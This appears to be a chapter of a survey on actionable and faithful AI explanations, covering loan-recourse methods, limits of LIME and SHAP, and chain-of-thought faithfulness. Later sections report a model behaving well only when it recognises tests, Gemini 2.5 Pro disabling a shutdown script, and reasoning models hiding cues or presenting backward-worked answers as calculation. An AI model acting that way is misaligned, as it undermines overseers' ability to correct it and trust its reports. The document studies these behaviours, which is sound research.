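People who want explanations to be actionable argue that most people ask for an explanation because they need to act on it. If an explanation doesn't help a loan applicant get a loan, it has failed that applicant, even if it is clear and true.

Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who receives it. The applicant, a loan officer who can overrule the score and a developer who can change the formula might all want to act on an explanation of the loan model. Each statement in the table is true but useful to only one of these three people.

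| Explanation | Applicant A | Loan officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more savings points would have got A the loan | Has a savings target | Does not learn whether the refusal was a mistake | Does not learn whether savings deserve so many points |
| H and J each missed approval by one point, and everyone else refused missed it by more | Gains nothing | Can review H and J first | Does not learn what to change |
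| Without the phone bonus, the lender would approve three of the ten applicants instead of five | Does not learn whether a phone would be enough | Does not learn which approvals to question | Can weigh the effect of removing the bonus |

### The person subject to the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people act on automated decisions without having to understand the model. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

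To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original application. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

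d(x, x′) = sum over all features of (size of the change ÷ MAD of that feature)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values and the median, so changes cost less in features that vary widely. Among the ten applicants, it is 1.5 for income and 1 for savings. A needs three more points, which cost 2 as income and 3 as savings. The closest counterfactual is therefore "With 7 income points, you would have got the loan." (The formula cannot price a change of phone, because most applicants lack a recent one and the MAD is zero.)

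A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different prediction, but the person may be unable to make that change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With race restricted to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students always included becoming white. A student could use this as evidence of discrimination, but not to get a better prediction. Wachter and colleagues accept that a single counterfactual may involve something a person cannot change even when a change they could make would also work, and recommend offering several.

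Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, instead build the limits on what a person can do into the search. Finding recourse then means solving this problem:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = approval, and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a set of changes, x + a is the resulting application, and A(x) contains the changes open to the applicant. For example, A(x) might include gaining a degree but not losing one. The solution is the easiest permitted change that flips the decision. It only has to flip the decision, so borrowing a phone could count.

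One of their cost measures is the largest percentile shift required in any feature. Gaining three income points would move A from the 30th percentile of the ten applicants to the 90th, at a cost of 0.6. Gaining two income points and one savings point would have a cost of only 0.4, and no combination of income and savings has a lower cost. Wachter and colleagues' distance measure produced different advice, so whoever chooses the cost measure influences the advice A receives.

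If the problem has no solution, the person has no recourse. For models that add up weighted inputs, Ustun and colleagues can use standard optimisation software to prove that no solution exists. Wachter and colleagues' search cannot prove this, because it may miss a change that does exist.

Suppose the lender gave the 3 points for being over 30 instead of for the phone, and the same four people received them, so every score stayed the same. The lender could truthfully tell A, "You would have got the loan if you were over 30." A would understand this at once. The explanation is faithful to the formula and names a cause of the decision, and the lender could publish the formula alongside it. But A cannot act on it, other than by waiting to get older.

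A may still have recourse through income and savings, depending on what A(x) allows. If A could gain at most one point in each before needing the money, A's score could reach only 9 and the problem would have no solution. With the same limits, H and J would still have recourse because each needs only one point, and so would E, who is over 30 and needs two.

A developer can also use the recourse problem to audit a model before releasing it. Ustun and colleagues trained several models to predict credit card defaults among 30,000 people, with increasing pressure to use fewer inputs. Accuracy barely changed, but fewer people had recourse, and its median difficulty, which they call cost, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The main obstacle was an input recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. They point out that a developer could replace it with a record of recent defaults. All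 the models were simple sums that an expert could read, but this did not guarantee recourse.

Lists of important inputs can fail applicants in the same way. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) say in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that American lenders typically give the inputs with the highest attributions as the reasons in a refusal notice. For one person in a public credit data set, the four inputs with the highest SHAP scores offered no recourse, because some, such as age, could not change, and no permitted change to the others would have led to approval. The only inputs that could have changed the result, monthly income and multiple credit lines, were not among the four.

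Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by *responsiveness*, the share of permitted changes to one input that would produce the desired decision. Suppose that in the age version of the loan model, A could reach any income or savings found among the ten applicants. A's income could rise by one, two, three or four points, and a rise of three or four would be enough, so income has a responsiveness of 0.5. Savings could rise by only one or two points, which would not be enough, so savings and age both have a responsiveness of 0. SHAP would still give age the 1.2 points it gave the phone, so a notice with two reasons based on SHAP would name income and age.

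The responsiveness score can also miss useful changes because it considers one input at a time. Savings score 0, even though applicant A would get the loan with one more savings point and two more income points. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants when they can succeed only by changing several inputs together.

Rudin's objection that the easiest change differs from person to person also applies to recourse. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs, especially after bad news. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit someone's needs may be worse than a list.

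### The professional using the system

Doctors, teachers and loan officers have to decide whether to follow a system's output when the decision mainly affects someone else. Mansi and colleagues asked nine doctors and five teachers in interviews what information they would want and what they would do with it. Each participant worked through a scenario using a mock-up screen. The doctors chose a drug dose with an AI recommendation, and the teachers placed students in computer science courses.

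The resulting catalogue has 12 categories of information, in four groups.

| Group | Information that participants wanted |
|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Which inputs affected the output; how different inputs would change the result |
| The model's creation | Technical details and accuracy; the developers' assumptions; the sources and use of data |
| The user's surroundings | Outside sources; the credentials of the people involved; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
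| Accountability | How to get help or report an error; consequences for the user; consequences for others |

Feature attributions and counterfactuals supply only the two categories in the top row. Participants most often mentioned outside sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines or state averages for students' test results. One doctor would have taken a pain specialist's rejection of the AI's advice more seriously than a junior doctor's. Another wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes. An officer reviewing H's application might likewise find a colleague's notes on a similar case more useful than a breakdown of the score.

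The catalogue also lists 60 actions. Participants would take 13 of them within the system, such as requesting more information, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a pharmacist. The other 30 are changes in a person's beliefs, feelings or plans. These changes made up 82% of the actions Mansi and colleagues counted in the interviews (2,190 of 2,660).

Mansi and colleagues defend counting changes in what people think, because these affect what they do next. One doctor said they would use information about the model's inputs to think of alternatives for a patient who had not tolerated a drug, which is clearly a step towards treatment. Greater trust is a weaker case, because a false but convincing explanation can also increase trust, and would then count as actionable. The participants were also describing what they would do with a screen that did not respond to them, so the catalogue is more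 useful as a list of actions to look for in real workplaces than as evidence of how often people take them.

### The developer changing the model

Developers can act on a model directly, for example by correcting its training data or editing its weights. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on how neural networks work should be judged by the decisions it makes possible. They call research actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research, such as a safer model.

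Orgad and colleagues assess actionability on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and *validation* is how much evidence they have that it works. If a researcher tells the lender that its phone bonus "may have implications for fairness", the finding is low on both. A recommendation to remove the bonus is concrete but untested. It gains validation if the developer rescores past loans without the bonus and finds that the new scores predict repayment at least as well.

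Some advocates of actionable interpretability think the field rewards the wrong things. Conferences accept new methods that nobody has applied to a practical problem, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. This figure does not show how common the problem is elsewhere, since people who submit to such a workshop have probably thought about applications more than most. Access is another barrier, because most methods need a model's weights, which many leading developers keep private.

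Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with ordinary techniques such as prompting (rewriting the model's instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further), which have often been better at steering language models. If a developer can fix a fault equally well by rewriting a prompt, studying the model's internals gives them no practical advantage. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether a fix works on other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

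Orgad and colleagues add that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. This is convincing when the finding predicted a specific effect, as in the Dallas experiment on Claude, but less so when the only evidence is that people did better, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting program would pass that test too. Orgad and colleagues do not rely on usefulness alone, since their criteria include a separate test of fidelity.

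### The pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already reorganised its work along similar lines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a long-term goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently during tests. It then chooses a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that would count as progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

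The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one saying it was in a test and one saying it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more research effort, did not work better than this simple subtraction.

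Google DeepMind acknowledges an alternative explanation for the result. If the difference between the two sets of activations also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour the researchers were trying to reveal. The team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

The simplest method is sometimes to change the prompt, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. The rewrite tested whether confusion explained the behaviour and gave developers a remedy.

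In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. The team learned more by using the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, because it recognises only explicit admissions of lying.

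### Research without a planned use

Judging research by its uses could discourage discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes this objection to the pragmatic programme with the story of Galileo's telescope. Galileo showed Venice's senators that it could reveal ships hours before the naked eye could see them, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because scientists can now take apart a second example of intelligence and study what thinking or belief consists of.

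A reader replied that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. His position therefore allows for choosing questions carefully, but he would accept scientific importance as reason enough to pursue one. Google DeepMind recommends a practical check much sooner, after a fixed period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks. Researchers would then find a task that confirms the insight, which could be as modest as predicting what a particular intervention will do.

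Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau. They want the field to keep track of actionability without requiring every project to have an immediate use. The Google DeepMind team also thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team expects that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

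Orgad and colleagues' own examples give Bau some support. They rate a 2021 study low on both concreteness and validation. The study described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores information under keys, but recommended no specific action. Other researchers later used this idea to develop methods for editing facts in a model, which Orgad and colleagues rate highly on both dimensions. A reviewer who judged the 2021 study only by the actions it proposed would have underrated it. But people remember the exploratory studies that proved useful, so one success does not show how often such studies do.

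## Can a short explanation be true to a complex model?

An explanation has to match the model and be short enough for people to follow. The lender's scoring formula allows both because it fits on one line. Some researchers have proved that a short explanation of a complex model must be wrong or incomplete somewhere. Others reply that scientists learn a great deal from simplifications that are false in detail.

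### A penalty for complexity

LIME, the tool that fits a simple model to a complex one near a single case, balances the two aims against each other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and g comes from a family that people may be able to read, such as decision trees or weighted sums. LIME compares f and g on altered versions of x, and the proximity measure πₓ gives less weight to versions farther from x. L measures how badly g matches f, usually as a weighted total of squared errors. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of inputs in a weighted sum.

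Suppose LIME explains D's score of 11, which consists of 5 points for income, 3 for savings and 3 for the phone. LIME varies the application by either keeping each of these or setting it to zero, which gives eight combinations. For simplicity, the table weights all eight equally, uses the average squared error for L, and allows each explanation to include a constant.

| Inputs in the explanation | L | Total if each input costs 1 | Total if each input costs 3 |
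|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.75 | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| Income | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Income and either savings or phone | 2.25 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| All three | 0 | 3 | 9 |

If the penalty for each input is 1, the best explanation is the lender's own formula. If the penalty is 3, the best explanation uses income alone. That explanation gives D a score of 8, which would mean a refusal, and leaves out the phone, which determined the outcome. The objective does not determine the right penalty, so somebody has to choose it.

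In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to a fixed number of inputs, and they suggest adjusting that number to what the user can handle. They accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, so they aim for a good match near one case. A weighted sum may fail even there if the model is irregular enough, but LIME can estimate how good the match is and show the estimate to the user.

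### The length of the shortest program

To prove something about every possible explanation, researchers need a measure of complexity that applies to decision trees, formulas and text. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but a record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians can still prove things about it.

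The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output on every input, which may have little to do with how many parameters the model has. If the lender trained a million-parameter network that made exactly the same decisions as the formula, the network would be no more complex than the formula in this sense. The formula would then be a short explanation that matched every decision, though not necessarily the network's internal steps.

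Rao (2025) proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation much simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, so the explanation could not be simpler than the model. Rudin reached a similar conclusion about surrogates, arguing that people could use a perfect one in place of the model.

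The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one case. The explanation could be wrong about half of all applicants, or about a single application that nobody will ever submit. Rao nevertheless concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error all at once. This does not follow if "error" means the share of cases an explanation gets wrong, because the theorem requires only one wrong case.

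Rao also argues that local explanations can be far simpler than global ones if the model's output hardly varies near the case being explained. For example, F scored 16, so the lender would approve anyone whose points differ from F's by no more than 6 in total. "The lender approves everyone this similar to F" is true of all these people and requires no formula. A local explanation never needs to be more complex than a global one, because an explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near any one case.

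For models whose outputs change gradually, Rao bounds the length of a local explanation, and the bound grows very slowly with the size of the neighbourhood. The proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that a single output value is accurate enough throughout. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into many small regions and assumes that a short program can supply the right value for each, which is not true in general. Even where the bound holds, the explanation may be of little use. The statement about F is short and faithful, but it does not show which inputs matter.

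### An inequality for complete fidelity

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Without its smaller terms, their inequality is

average prediction error + average length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output

All three quantities are in bits. The prediction error is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct output. It is 0 when q is 1, 1 when q is one half, and 10 when q is 1/1,024. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision. The complexity of the correct output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input.

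The inequality holds because anyone with a full explanation of a model can work out the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method then needs only about −log₂ q more bits to pick out the correct output. The explanation and these bits together are enough to produce that output from the input, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so.

Suppose a model can recite a long novel when given its title. The title contains almost none of the text, so any program that produces the text from the title must be long. If the model rarely makes a mistake, a completely faithful explanation must contain nearly all the missing information, so it will be about as long as a compressed copy of the novel.

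Suzuki and Wang's result, which they call a quadrilemma, is that a complex task, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete fidelity cannot all occur together. People can rarely make the task simpler, and they don't want a worse model or an explanation they cannot understand. Suzuki and Wang therefore recommend giving up complete fidelity and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

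The inequality uses an explanation's length in place of its interpretability because, Suzuki and Wang argue, people can read and remember only a limited amount. Since a very long explanation is certainly unreadable, proving that no short explanation exists also proves that no interpretable one does, even though a short explanation may be unreadable too. A long explanation can be easy to follow if it is repetitive, like "01" a million times, but then a short description of the pattern would be just as faithful, and the inequality also rules out that short description.

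The inequality restricts explanations less than the word "quadrilemma" suggests. A program can always print the correct output directly, so the output's complexity is never much greater than its length. The minimum length of an explanation is therefore close to zero for a yes-or-no loan decision, and at most about a page for a one-page answer, which people can read. The full inequality contains a constant that depends on the program used to interpret the explanation, and therefore on the information already built into it. For example, if the model recites a novel, someone who knows that novel by heart only needs to be told which one it is.

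Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task either. Suzuki and Wang's evidence that language tasks are complex enough is that programs generated text poorly until researchers built very large models. They describe the claim as a hypothesis for future experience to confirm.

### What a partial explanation can miss

Suzuki and Wang's result concerns complete fidelity, and Rao's concerns explanations much simpler than the model. Neither establishes whether a partial explanation contains what a particular person needs. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of one that did. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training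 examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation left out most of the classifier's behaviour but gave a developer good reason not to trust the classifier outside this dataset.

A partial explanation can also leave out what its reader wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline cases. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

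Two hypothetical lenders score people on savings alone. An applicant has 3 savings points, and the baseline is two other people, with 0 and 6 points.

| Savings points | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from lender X | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Score from lender Y | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Both lenders give the applicant a 5 and the baseline an average of 3. Because savings are the only input, completeness requires attributing 2 points to savings in each case. But one more savings point would raise the applicant's score with X and lower it with Y. The attribution is correct by its own definition, but the applicant can't tell from it whether to save more.

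Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for any behaviour someone might want to detect near a case, two models can have the same attribution even though only one behaves that way. Suppose a test uses only attributions to tell whether a model's output rises or falls with savings. If it is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is right at most 10% of the time for some models whose output falls. Guessing "rises" nine times out of ten without the attribution would do just as well.

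The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include something, possibly just one training example, outside the range of changes the person is asking about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as neural networks can. The theorem does not apply if A knows that the lender's score is a weighted sum. A could then divide the 1.2 points of the shortfall attributed to the phone by 0.4, the share of applicants with a recent phone, and recover the true value of 3 points. For very small changes, the gradient answers the question reliably, but SHAP and integrated gradients may still fail because they depend on baseline cases far away.

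The theorem is about the worst case, so real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, so they are weaker evidence about attributions to larger regions.

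Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on many altered inputs. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models that are sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a question as specific as A's, one run with a recent phone is enough.

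Another approach is to attribute a model's output to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for grouped attributions. A slightly more elaborate explanation may then be enough to recover what the simpler format lost.

### Simplifications that are false in detail

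The theorems do not settle the philosophical question of whether a partly false explanation can still give real understanding. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) examines what he calls the rationalisation objection, which holds that a surrogate offers a made-up rationale and little understanding because it works differently from the model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn from models with the same faults.

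His main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules interact, but the law is nearly right in a wide range of conditions, and physicists know its limits. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an idealisation. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase for such distortions, "felicitous falsehoods", and applies the idea to opaque AI models.

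Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealisation and argues that LIME can provide all of them:

- **Simplification.** LIME replaces a network's calculation with a weighted sum that a person could work through.
- **Flagging.** Setting an influence to zero shows people that it makes no important difference. LIME does this when it greys out parts of a picture.
- **Focus.** An idealised model can ignore real influences to make one pattern easier to see. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. LIME ignores the effects of large changes to an application, which are usually less useful to an applicant than small ones.

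Fleisher admits that simplicity alone proves little, since a mistaken model can be simple too. He also acknowledges that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which inputs mattered, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that these methods can, in principle, give people real understanding.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) had already compared surrogates with scientific models in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, and were more cautious. They consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict a system's decisions and recognise how it might fail. But they liken such a model to a do-it-yourself kit, because people have to construct their own explanations from it, and think other kinds of explanation may take people less effort.

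Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not in itself a problem, but wants a test to tell good idealisations from deceptive ones. On the theory Sullivan adopts, an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. The gas law passes at low pressure and high temperature, where molecular interactions have almost no effect. Sullivan contrasts it with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan concludes that leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail the test.

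The same false statement can pass this test for one applicant and fail it for another. For example, the claim that applicants need 10 points of income and savings combined leaves out the phone, which did not affect F's approval but decided D's.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a particular problem for flagging, because a SHAP value of zero does not guarantee that an input makes no difference. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took a SHAP value near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. The researchers may have been right, but the SHAP values could not establish that. The theorem does not cover LIME, which had mixed results in the experiments, so users have to check for each model whether LIME's zeros can be trusted.

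Even a successful idealisation of a model gives scientists understanding of the model, which they may mistake for understanding of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that perfect fidelity would not remove this risk. Scientists check a model's predictions against outcomes, and they check an explanation against the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes. They therefore think that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can at most suggest how something might work, and only with some support from outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment.

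## Do language models' readable accounts match their computation?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which almost anyone can follow, while reading a feature attribution or a circuit diagram correctly takes some training. But the explanation is just as easy to read when the model reached its answer in a different way from the one described.

Many researchers assume that such accounts are faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought by how they used the chains. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

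### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers add a cue to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model that made the same decisions and wrote out its reasoning for them. An auditor could test the model on D as follows.

1. Submit D's application without the recent phone. The model refuses the loan.
2. Submit the application again with the phone. The model approves it.
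3. Conclude that the phone changed the decision, since nothing else was different.
4. Read the chain of thought for the approval. If it discusses only income and savings, it leaves out what decided the case.

The same test on F would show nothing, because the model approves F with or without the phone. Researchers therefore count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose chain acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

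Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the ordering in their chains of thought, and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

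Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

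Young scored the chains in two ways. One used a language model to judge whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any chain containing telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The table shows the results for six of the tested models.

| Model | Acknowledgement rate, telltale words and panel | Acknowledgement rate, single judge |
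|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The choice of scoring method can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the single judge and first by the other method. For the professor hint, the overall rate is 53.9% by one method and 97.3% by the other. A chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Researchers have to decide whether that counts, much as they have to decide what claim a fidelity score tests.

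DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 74.8% is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, but this does not show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The kind of hint also made a large difference. As scored by the single judge, the acknowledgement rate was only 35.5% for hints that presented an answer as the model's own earlier one, compared with 79.4% for hints that presented it as stolen from the answer key. Model size made little difference.

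A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning, so the gap alone does not show concealment, although Young interprets it as suppression. The gap still matters to someone like A, who would probably see only the final answer.

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) also tested cues delivered through a tool, as when an AI agent looks up a user's emails. The questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, had no agreed answer, and the cue indicated which side the user favoured. Some cues summarised the user's views, while others were raw material, such as emails,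 from which the model had to infer those views. A chain of thought passed only if it stated an intention to fit the answer to the user's preference.

Among answers that matched the user's preference, all 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

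Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model followed the cue without saying so:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain states the intention)

Unstated adoption is the share of all answers that follow the cue without saying so in their chain of thought. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those say so, unstated adoption is 30%. Telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored changed the gap in unstated adoption between tools and user messages by at most 7 percentage points for any model.

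Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. In those cases the model did not intend to match it, so there was no such intention for the chain of thought to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they could not rule out coincidence for individual answers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

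A hint test can show that a chain of thought left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to learn that. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses the same tracing method as the Dallas experiment to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

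Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, nothing ensures that the explanation matches the method. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, Claude gave a justification, which shows why 95 is correct, rather than a rationale, which would show how Claude arrived at 95.

A prediction test could easily miss this mismatch. Someone who believed Claude's explanation would correctly predict its answer to every sum that it gets right. They would be more likely to mispredict its mistakes, because they might expect errors caused by forgotten carries when the real cause was a poor estimate.

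Claude gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it may still misrepresent the reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude did compute the intermediate step it wrote down. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude cannot easily calculate, and the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4, gave the cosine as 0.8 and presented this as the result of a calculation.

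A chain of thought can also contain a mistake that does not affect the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A reader who followed the written steps exactly would reach a different answer than the model did.

Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, so Claude may also add numbers using paths that the researchers did not see.

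### Putting activations into words

Tracing even a short prompt took the researchers a few hours. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, are easier to use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers record its activation at one word, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
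2. A copy of the model called the verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages describing the activation.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. A program compares the rebuilt activation with the original. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the two more alike, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

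The score is the share of variance recovered:

score = 1 − (average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions ÷ average squared distance between activations and their mean)

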